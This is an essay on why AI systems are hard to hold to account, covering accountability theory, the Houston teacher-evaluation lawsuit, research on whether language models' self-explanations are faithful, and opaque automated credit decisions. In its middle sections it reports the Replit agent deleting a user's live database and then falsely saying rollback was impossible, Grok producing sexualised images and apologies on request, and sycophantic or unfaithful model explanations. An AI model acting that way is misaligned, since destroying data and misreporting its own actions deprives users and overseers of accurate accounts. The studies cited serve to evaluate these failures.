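# Why AI systems are hard to question, argue with or punish, and how accountability fails in practice

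## What does it mean to hold an AI system to account?

Accountability means that people who hold power over others must explain how they used it, answer questions about their explanation, and face consequences if it falls short. Courts, parliaments, auditors and professional bodies exist partly for this purpose. Software now makes or shapes many of the decisions they examine, such as who gets a loan, which prisoner gets parole, and how a car reacts to an object in its path. Some of that software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the narrow sense, which derives its rules from large amounts of data and may reach results in ways that even its programmers don't know exactly. Some of it is ordinary statistics. Both cause much the same problems for the people affected, who struggle to learn why a decision went against them and, if it was wrong, to find anyone who will answer for it.

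The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to report what they owned, so subjects owed an account to their ruler. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes how this later reversed, until authorities owed accounts to citizens. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, wanted a way to establish which European Union officials answered to anyone. Much of the later work on AI starts from his definition of accountability.

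### Actor, forum, consequences

Bovens defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is the person or organisation that owes an explanation, and the forum is whoever may demand one, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. Accountability usually has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, especially after a failure, justifies it. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

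With the word "may", Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. He also avoids the word "sanction", which would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still often secure redress. Writers on AI mostly use "sanction" anyway, to mean anything from a fine to a ruined reputation.

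The definition requires more than transparency. A company that publishes its software's source code is being transparent, but it has not been held to account until a particular forum examines the code and has the standing to act on what it finds.

Several forums can also demand an account of the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Suppose a doctor gives a patient the wrong drug. A disciplinary tribunal asks whether she met the standards of her profession, and a civil court asks whether she or the hospital owes the patient money. The hospital's managers ask whether she followed procedure, while a health inspectorate may care more about whether the procedure was good. Each forum wants different information and applies its own test, so the tribunal might clear her and the court still award damages.

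With AI, the more common difficulty is that the wrong people oversee the system. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, points out that a system can be fully accountable in one relationship and severely unaccountable in another. He compares this to the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. Software that reports faithfully to the company running it can likewise be unaccountable to the people it turns down.

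### A chain of states, and the step that goes missing

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) adapts the three stages to AI by drawing them as a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow has some probability of being the next move. A person delegates a task to an AI system. A forum asks for an explanation and gets a response, which the two sides debate. The forum then makes a judgement and imposes a sanction, and the AI system is updated. The process can return to debate or to a new request if the judgement is incomplete, and it can go directly from a request to an update if the developer sees the problem and fixes it.

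Kun makes the update a separate state because he thinks accountability is meant to improve future conduct, and reward and punishment are only tools for doing so. But he holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, since nothing else compels a powerful actor to take part.

Kun's most useful observation is that work on AI accountability concentrates on the request and the response, and often does not mention discussion between the two sides. Research on government has a similar gap. Kun cites a 2013 study of bureaucracies by Brandsma and Schillemans, who found very few quantitative studies of the discussion phase, even though a forum may use discussion to work out what is at stake and an actor may learn from it what the forum wants.

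Even Kun's example of accountability done well skips this step. The company pymetrics screened job applicants with algorithms and promised to test them against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a hiring process is considered harmful if one group's hiring rate falls below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Outside researchers audited the company in 2020. They requested information, evaluated it among themselves, requested more, and announced that pymetrics had passed. If they had found faults, the company would have had 30 days to address them before publication. Kun marks the debate state as omitted and counts the announcement of results as the sanction. By Bovens's measure this is a rather weak case of accountability, because the exchange between the auditors and the company did not include the rejected applicants, who had the most reason to argue.

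### Who is the actor?

Kun's chapter is inconsistent about who should be held to account, a problem throughout the subject. In the summary, Kun complains that nobody can question or sanction today's AI, which suggests that the software itself should answer. In the chapter's definition, however, the forum questions "a responsible party". "The AI is unaccountable" can therefore mean either that software cannot be the actor who answers to the forum, or that the people behind the software have avoided that role.

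Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, argues for the first claim and then sets it aside as a distraction. Algorithms have no beliefs or obligations, she writes, and cannot explain their behaviour, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Chatbots now answer when someone asks why they did something, which weakens part of that argument, but answering does not put them under an obligation to anyone.

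Lechterman reports that the philosophers Floridi and Sanders dissent, arguing that AI can be accountable without being responsible, much as an animal can, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Whether deletion counts as a sanction depends partly on how the word is used. Deletion does change what the software does next, but it requires no explanation from anyone and does nothing for the person the software harmed, so it falls well short of the relationship Bovens describes.

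Johnson suggests that the designers and users of algorithms, including the organisations that deploy them, fill the role of actor. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument in *A relationship and not a thing*. They argue that the phrase "algorithmic accountability" can lead people to look for algorithms that have accountability as a property, when the point was that developers and operators should answer to those their systems affect.

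Most familiar cases fit this second reading. When a school district dismisses teachers or a benefits office accuses claimants because of a score, an organisation chose the software and acted on its output. The same is true in the case of Robert Williams, who sued after the Detroit police wrongly arrested him in a case involving facial recognition. Metcalf and colleagues use his suit to show how limited the legal options are. Williams could demand changes because he had been injured personally, but the law offers no way to bring a general challenge to the biased data such a system may have been trained on. The first reading matters in practice mainly when someone proposes to punish a chatbot itself, or when no person can be found behind an autonomous system. Kun accepts that AI might one day become powerful enough to evade accountability altogether.

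Johnson reads Bovens as saying that accountability requires the actor and the forum to share a belief that the actor owes an explanation, so an organisation that denies this obligation would not be accountable at all. She disagrees, because it would then be impossible to defy accountability. She instead treats accountability as a social practice that can be partly established. After a bridge collapse, investigators can compare each beam with standards for manufacture, design and installation. In 2022 she saw few comparable norms for choosing training data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, and without them a forum has little to judge against.

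The forum can fail too. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a regulator that deals only with the companies it oversees tends to drift towards their priorities. They therefore include the public as a third party, with the right to challenge the regulator's judgements in court.

### Four ways for the actor to slip away

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues found that these barriers had mostly grown with machine learning.

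The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say whose act caused the harm. Machine learning adds people at every stage, including those who define the task, collect the data, train the model, choose among versions of it and monitor it after release. Many developers also start from a model trained by another company, whose own staff add to the number of contributors. Bovens described the problem in government and listed ways a forum can deal with it: hold the organisation liable as a single body, call its head to answer for everyone, single out any member, or apportion blame to each individual. The last option is the fairest, but it needs the most information, and outsiders to a machine-learning project lack that information.

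**Bugs.** Developers have long presented software errors as a natural hazard that comes with what Nissenbaum called "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". In 1996 this was often just an excuse, but it is harder to dismiss now because statistical models are expected to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developer can treat the mistake as part of the expected 6 percent error rate.

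**Blaming the computer.** Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. Here too, statistics give developers a new excuse, because they can present the error rate as a fact about the system when people decided that the rate was good enough for release. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can switch between excuses, calling a mistake a bug and, if that fails, saying that the model performs to specification. Sometimes the scapegoat is a person, as when drivers are blamed for accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature.

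Software companies have claimed ever stronger property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do. Trade secrecy blocks a forum when it asks for information, and the terms of service obstruct it again when it tries to impose sanctions. Liability differs slightly from accountability, because it requires compensating the victim rather than stepping forward to answer for the harm. Cooper and colleagues still favour strict liability, meaning compensation without proof of fault, for some of these harms. When so many people contribute to a harm that blame is impossible to assign, strict liability at least moves the cost from the victim to whoever was best placed to prevent it.

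They take some encouragement from research on fairness. Computer scientists came to expect one another to correct discriminatory outputs rather than dismiss them as ordinary bugs. This is good evidence that professional norms can change, but weaker evidence about accountability, because a norm among researchers doesn't give people who suffer discrimination anyone to question.

### Explanation, recourse and contestation

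A person who has received a bad decision from an AI system may want an explanation, recourse or a chance to contest it, and offering one in place of another causes much confusion. An explanation tells her why the system produced its output. Recourse gives her a way to get a better result next time. Contestation means challenging the decision she already has as wrong or unjustified.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) illustrates recourse with a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview stage. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. It draws on a past decision, but its purpose is to change a future one, whereas contestation challenges the past decision itself. Even as advice it can mislead, because it assumes that each feature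 of a person's life can change without affecting the others, which is rarely true.

Recourse also assumes that the system was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) uses this assumption to distinguish recourse from contestation: someone who follows a recourse recommendation trusts the decision, whereas someone who contests it may be pointing to false information about herself that, once corrected, would have changed the result. If the applicant did have the second internship and the database had lost it, telling her to get another is useless. She needs to see the record and be heard by someone with the power to correct it.

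### The Houston teachers

Kun's example of accountability gone wrong is a dispute over teacher evaluation in Houston, Texas. It involved all of these obstacles, although the software was a statistical model rather than modern machine learning. In the 2011–12 school year the Houston Independent School District began to rate teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to growth in pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. Roughly, the system took the difference between the average growth of a teacher's pupils and the state average, and divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands, so teachers with ratios of −2.01 and −1.99 got different ratings even though the difference was meaningless.

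The school district delegated the scoring almost entirely. It neither calculated the scores nor verified them, and hired nobody else to check them, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017). Yet it relied on them heavily. From 2012 to 2014, pupil performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012, low value-added growth became a ground for not renewing a contract, and the district set a target of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Courthouse News reported this as a goal of firing the other 85 percent. Between 20 and 25 percent actually left in each of the three years on record. The scores also affected bonuses, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, by the teachers' union AFT.

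Accountability first failed when teachers requested information about their scores. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and refused to show them to the teachers or the school district. The district then rejected public-records requests, saying it did not have the information. It gave teachers only a general description of the method, guidance on reading the report, and a list of the pupils linked to each teacher, which was not enough for anyone to check a score. The teachers' expert witness, who had far greater access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

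Texas law formally provided for debate by giving a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, where she could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But she had no way to show that her score was wrong, and the court found it unbelievable that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher. Proving an error would not have helped much either. According to the district's guidance, correcting one teacher's data meant paying to re-run the analysis for the entire district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge saw a deeper problem in this, because if each score depends on all the others, a teacher needs the data behind every score to verify her own.

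Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, and in May 2017 the US District Court gave the ruling that the internal procedure could not. It relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled them to test the evidence for themselves. The Houston judge applied the same rule to the teachers' scores. He said that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he did not conclude that SAS must open its code.

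The judge refused to dismiss one of the teachers' claims but dismissed three others. This was a narrower result than Kun's account suggests. Kun writes that the teachers "won in court" about a decade after the algorithm arrived and that its use then ended. The surviving claim concerned only whether a teacher could verify that her score had been correctly calculated, by the vendor's own method and from the right data. The judge rejected the challenge to whether the scores measured good teaching, holding that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", as courts had already held in similar cases from Florida and Tennessee. Another dismissed claim, that the system was too vague to tell teachers how to earn a higher rating, was in effect a demand for recourse.

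Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the case settled without a trial that October, about six years after the system came in. The teachers had asked for no damages, and the school district paid $237,000 in legal fees. SAS, which had built the system and kept its workings secret, was not a defendant and owed nothing. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify. According to AFT, it also agreed to set up a panel of staff and district representatives to discuss teacher appraisal, which is the nearest the case came to Kun's debate step.

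The case didn't lead to a software update either. The school district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, before the ruling, though it told the court that it was still considering value-added models, including the SAS product. The settlement made it harder for the district to return to such models. The local union's president, Zeph Capo, said that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard the court had set.

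## Can you question an AI system about its decisions, or argue with it?

The Houston teachers could not question the software that rated them. Anyone can ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply within seconds, but the reply's reliability depends on how the model produced it.

### What happens when someone asks "why?"

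A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for each one that could come next in the conversation, picks one, adds it to the conversation and repeats. Suppose a recruiter pastes in a CV, asks whether to interview the candidate, and gets the answer "no". Reaching that answer took an enormous number of arithmetic operations, but the conversation shows only the result. When the recruiter asks why, the model runs the same procedure on the conversation, which now includes the "no" and the new question. It generates words that are likely to follow such a question, and these tend to be the reasons a sensible recruiter might give.

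When a model explains a "no", it never looks up a record of how it arrived at that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to doubt such explanations, because they come from the same process as the answer, without any information about how that process went. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, so a recruiter who requests a decision with reasons may get a different decision from one who requests the decision alone.

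The reasons a model gives for a decision may still be correct. The same model produced both the decision and the explanation, so it might describe its own tendencies correctly even without a record of the particular case. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it does.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the decision, and merely plausible if it sounds right. Researchers can't find the cause by reading the billions of numbers inside a model, so they test it from outside by changing one factor, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that factor.

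*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations with a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, wanted to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Since nothing else changed, the added word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy. An explanation that still described a generous colleague would be unfaithful.

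A faithful explanation must also leave out "secretly" if the word makes no difference to the answer. Otherwise a model could pass the test by mentioning every word in the question. Cheah and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every factor scores zero, as does one that mentions none.

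### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Earlier tests mostly planted misleading hints. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint could influence a model's answer without the model mentioning it in its written reasoning. Researchers were still using such hints in 2025, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that newer models are rarely misled by them, which leaves fewer and fewer cases to measure.

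They started instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Another AI model, the observer, saw each answer and predicted the first model's answer about a person who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers, explanations made all 18 models easier to predict, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

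The gains look small partly because the observers were often right without help. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of one third. The gain was about that large for the best models and 11 percent for the weakest.

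To test how much of this benefit comes from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five model families, which is evidence that they contain some information the unrelated model's explanations lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, out of roughly 30 to 36, so plausible reasons from an unrelated model provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

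The failures matter more than the average to someone disputing a decision. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

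Normalised gain was lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind, at 6 percent, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 43 percent. The other results don't really support the conclusion that models hide their prejudices. When models estimated people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to put complicated judgements into words. Even if models aren't hiding prejudice, a rejected applicant still has no way to know whether the explanation she gets is misleading.

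### Asking what would have changed the decision

A stricter test is to ask the model what would have changed its decision, then make that change and check the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found that when leading models were asked for any change to the input that would reverse their decision, they almost always gave one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, they usually gave one that did not reverse it. An applicant who relied on the second kind of answer might spend a year getting the recommended experience and be turned down again.

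Larger models seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models of different sizes from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model judged a text, for example whether a film review was positive, edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own verdict, then judged the edited version afresh. The share of edits that reversed the verdict was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. But these models are fairly old, and the trend may not continue, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and faithfulness among proprietary models.

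Kalyvas and colleagues also told the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but fewer of them reversed the verdict. A reader comparing the two sets of explanations by eye would probably have picked the less faithful set.

Rejected applicants are often told they lacked something. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this kind of reason on six small open models, using quiz questions rather than job applications. The model picked an answer from several options, each with a short profile, and named something missing from the profile of an option it had ruled out, such as a date of death. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

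When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. In three of the models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The effect did not reappear in the other three models, or in the original three when they had six options instead of four. The firmest result was that an irrelevant sentence swayed the choice more when added to the profile the model had complained about than when added to another profile. The models may have been better at identifying which rejected option was a close contender than at explaining why they rejected it.

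### Can developers train models to explain themselves?

Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted factor when it had changed the decision and for leaving it out when it hadn't. The correlation between a factor's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a type of question that was absent from the training. They also tried training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their decision. The models became good at this, but their explanations still left the factor out or denied that it mattered.

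The training did not carry over well from one kind of influence to another. Some models learned to disclose the effect of stray words, others the effect of remarks such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". When tested on the kind they hadn't been trained on, the highest notable correlation was 0.178, and only one of the two models reached it. This is a serious weakness for accountability, because an unfair decision may well depend on an influence that nobody thought to train for. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which factors mattered to the models' decisions, and they did not update those labels, so the decisions may have drifted towards them.

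Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these tests are reliable. Changing one factor is informative only if everything else stays fixed, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. Some models still label the mood of a text after researchers have deleted every emotional word, apparently by using background knowledge. These objections are serious for tests that rely on a single run and artificial edits, but weaker against the work of Mayne and colleagues, who took their comparison cases from real records and estimated the effect of randomness. For one model, randomness explained about a third of the gap between its score and a perfect score.

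There is still no agreed measure of whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A vendor that advertises faithful explanations is therefore reporting a score on one of several tests.

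People often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, so Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as arguments to check rather than as accounts of what the model did. That seems right. If the stated reason for rejecting a candidate is that she has no management experience, she can point to the line in her CV that shows otherwise, though she still won't know whether that line would have changed the decision.

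### Winning an argument with a chatbot

When a claimant persuades a benefits officer that a decision was wrong, the officer can reopen the file. Her admission carries some weight with her employer, and she may handle similar cases differently afterwards. A chatbot can make the same admission without any of these effects. The decision stands unless someone has given the chatbot the power to change it. An ordinary conversation does not alter the model, so the next claimant deals with the same one.

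The concession is also weak evidence that the decision was wrong. Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, so a model under pressure may accept a bad argument as readily as a good one. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Herrewijnen and colleagues link it to the persuasiveness of the models' explanations.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building software with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database. The agent's messages called this "a catastrophic error of judgement" and, at Lemkin's request, rated its severity on a 100-point scale. According to his posts in the AI Incident Database, they also said he could not restore the data because every version was gone, but the rollback worked. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, Fortune (2025) reported. Further questioning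 could not have established which, but trying the rollback showed that the data was recoverable. A user who took the agent's confession as a sign of reliability might have given up on the data.

The safety improvements came from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, not from the confession. After Lemkin complained, Masad announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

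A few months later, journalists mistook a chatbot's output for a statement from its owner. On 28 December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Reuters, CNBC and other outlets then reported that Grok had apologised and was fixing its safeguards. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traced the apology to a user who had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology note". When another user asked for a "defiant non-apology", Grok wrote one that called the image "just pixels".

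The apology included an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. But xAI had not posted the apology and had been silent for days, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted. Reuters asked the company for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Several days after the apology, Wired found that Grok had produced at least 90 images of women in swimwear or various states of undress in under five minutes.

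The real change came from X, the social network where Grok posts. The New York Times (2026) reported that X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later barred requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then Grok had produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days.

The reporters had some excuse, because xAI also speaks through Grok's account. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, a message on the account said that "we" were removing them, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) treated it as a company statement. A few days later the account posted an apology for "horrific behavior", which Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, judged also appeared to be official. Company announcements and text that any user can prompt Grok to write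 appear under the same name, so nobody can hold xAI to a promise posted there without first establishing whether the company or Grok wrote it.

### A true explanation of a wrong decision

Many decisions about credit and benefits come from scoring models, which are far simpler than language models. Here the operator can often give an explanation that is exactly right, and it may still be useless to the person who needs it. Imagine a lender that approves anyone with a score of at least 12, using this formula:

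score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 3 × missed payments

A lender gives an applicant 15 points for her income of 30,000 and subtracts 6 for two missed payments on her record, so she scores 9. The lender tells her that she would have been approved with 6,000 more in income, but one of the missed payments belongs to someone else.

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
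| As recorded | 30,000 | 2 | 9 | Rejected |
| As the lender advises | 36,000 | 2 | 12 | Approved |
| With the record corrected | 30,000 | 1 | 12 | Approved |

The lender's explanation is true of the model, but because of it she may look for a better-paid job when she already qualifies for the loan. An equally true explanation, that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, would have exposed the mistake. The explanation she gets depends on how the lender defines the smallest change, and there is no neutral way to weigh 6,000 in income against a missed payment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* warns of "explanation hacking", in which a decision-maker picks whichever true explanation suits it. For errors in the data, the paper recommends a much simpler approach than explanation: showing applicants their records and asking whether they are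 correct.

Discrimination is harder to detect. A rejected job applicant may want to know whether she would have got an interview if she were white, or a man, or a white man. Perhaps only the last of these would have changed the result, so someone has to check the combinations, and their number grows exponentially with the number of suspect characteristics. The paper proposes letting applicants ask the model their own what-if questions, but only a limited number, because unlimited questions could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information. Many applicants wouldn't know what to ask, so the proposal also includes case workers to help them. All this makes counterfactual explanations much less appealing as a cheap way to satisfy a complaint.

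### What would show that a decision was wrong?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues more generally that an explanation of a decision may not show that the decision was wrong. Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that someone almost identical to her was approved, and that two people so similar should get the same result. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. The paper proves similar results for several common methods of explanation. Most models make errors somewhere, and even combined with correct common-sense judgments, these explanations show at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

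A corrected record is much stronger evidence. If the applicant proves that the second missed payment isn't hers, the lender can rerun the formula and get 12, and it would then have to overrule its own model to refuse her.

Sometimes the record is accurate but leaves out something important. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce early drafts and a version history that the software didn't use. With ideal models, taking more evidence into account can never increase the expected number of wrong decisions, so a school that wants to punish only cheats has good reason to look at the drafts. In practice, nobody can calculate how much weight to give them, and the student has to negotiate with a person.

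People can also complain when equally good models disagree about them. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models with about the same overall accuracy but different verdicts on individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 reject an applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever verdict is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong. If the lender picked one of the 100 arbitrarily, it had at least a 40 percent chance of deciding her case wrongly by its own standard of acceptable risk. The applicant can make this argument without understanding how any of the models work.

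However, the calculation assumes that the record is correct. In the case of the misattributed payment, all 100 models might reject the applicant because they all use the same false entry. So although disagreement between models is a reason to review a decision, agreement doesn't show that the record is correct.

All of this costs money, and what-if access could expose trade secrets. The paper argues that a decision-maker who can't support a proper challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. Its approach also holds decision-makers only to their own principles, so it doesn't help someone who thinks the lender's idea of acceptable risk is unfair or that the data reflect past discrimination.

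### Don't people make up their reasons too?

Some critics of a right to explanation argue that it holds software to a higher standard than people. A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and may think of a respectable reason afterwards. Testers can routinely give software the same file again with the applicant's race changed, but a loan officer would remember the first version. Rastogi put 1,264 unaltered questions to models a second time, with random variation switched off, and got the same choice every time. Mayne and colleagues compared thousands of near-identical cases, far more than any official could judge without being influenced by the earlier ones.

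The critics are right that testing software is a better way to find a hidden influence across many cases than questioning people. But someone needs access to the software, and in Houston even the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. Rerunning a decision also requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, so it is possible only if the organisation has kept both.

An official who explains a decision commits herself to the reason she gives, so a superior or a judge can ask her to defend it and notice if she ignores it in the next case. She can also consider a fact that the form had no space for. A chatbot's reason commits nobody until a person with authority adopts it. An organisation could combine the advantages of software and officials by rerunning its software on a disputed case and making a named official answer for the result, but the person it turned down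 can't rerun the software herself.

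## Why do organisations give no usable explanation?

The Houston teachers knew that software had rated them and which company had made it. Many people don't know even that much. In October 2023 a man in Austria applied for an electricity and gas contract through a service that handles sign-ups for customers. Within a minute the supplier, go green energy, sent one email welcoming him as a new customer and another turning him down because of his credit rating. The supplier's privacy policy did not mention automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), established that no human had taken part only after he complained. It relied partly on the timing, since nobody could review an application, query a database, make a decision and write an email in one minute.

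A slower system would have given him no such clue, because a rejection letter that arrives after three weeks looks the same whether an official or a program made the decision.

### Nobody mentions the software

Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, but the lists depend on agencies to report their own systems. On 27 August 2026 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, issued a follow-up to his 2023 audit of AI in New York City's agencies. The city still had no complete inventory and relied on each agency to say which tools it used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Some risk assessments were voluntary, and residents had no formal way to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, and there was still no agreement on what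 counts as AI.

The city replied that its latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of tools. That may be true, but nobody outside the agencies can tell how many tools it left out. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, is supposed to evaluate the tools and set up a process for complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted six posts for it and announced nothing about its work.

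New York State has the same problem on a larger scale. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public. Their list of 19 programs left out the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010 to detect fraud. It also left out the State Police, although contract records show that they use an AI service to monitor threats. The director of the state's technology office guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". Agencies may ask to keep a tool off the list for privacy or safety reasons, so a reader can't tell whether a missing system was forgotten or withheld.

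Even a complete inventory would show only that an agency uses a system, not whether the agency used it on a particular person's file. That person needs to be told when she gets the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions that significantly affect them, but an organisation first judges for itself whether its decision qualifies. Go green energy argued that turning the man down had no significant effect because he found another supplier. The authority found that he had signed a less favourable contract with a competitor while he waited, and ruled that go green energy should have told him about the automated decision.

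### Each company points to the next

Go green energy told the man to take any questions to KSV1870, the credit agency that had supplied his score. KSV1870 answered that its scores could support another company's decision, and later told the authority that it had no say in whom go green energy accepted. When the man asked go green energy for the logic of the decision, it referred him to KSV1870's information about the score. KSV1870 knew how it calculated scores, and go green energy knew how it used them, so neither could explain the whole decision alone.

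Other decisions involve more companies. Suppose a bank buys lending software that runs on another company's language model and draws on a third company's records. If an applicant disputes a refusal, the evidence is likely to be spread out like this:

- The data supplier has the records about her and knows where they came from.
- The model's developer knows how it trained the model and when it replaced one version with another.
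- The software vendor has the settings, such as the instructions it gives the model and the score below which the software recommends a refusal.
- The bank, which is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on other people), has her application and the letter it sent her.

The bank owes her the explanation but has the least information to base it on. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds behind a specific result. A bank with such a log can tell her only that her file went in and a "no" came out. It could insist on better access when it buys the software, though the vendor may refuse, as SAS did in Houston.

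European courts have responded by making more of the companies involved answer for automated decisions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Rijo points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that this brought credit agencies as well as lenders under the GDPR's limits on such decisions. An applicant would struggle to prove how heavily a lender relied on a score, because she can't see inside either company. The German regional court LG Bayreuth made this easier in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) by presuming that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless the evidence shows otherwise.

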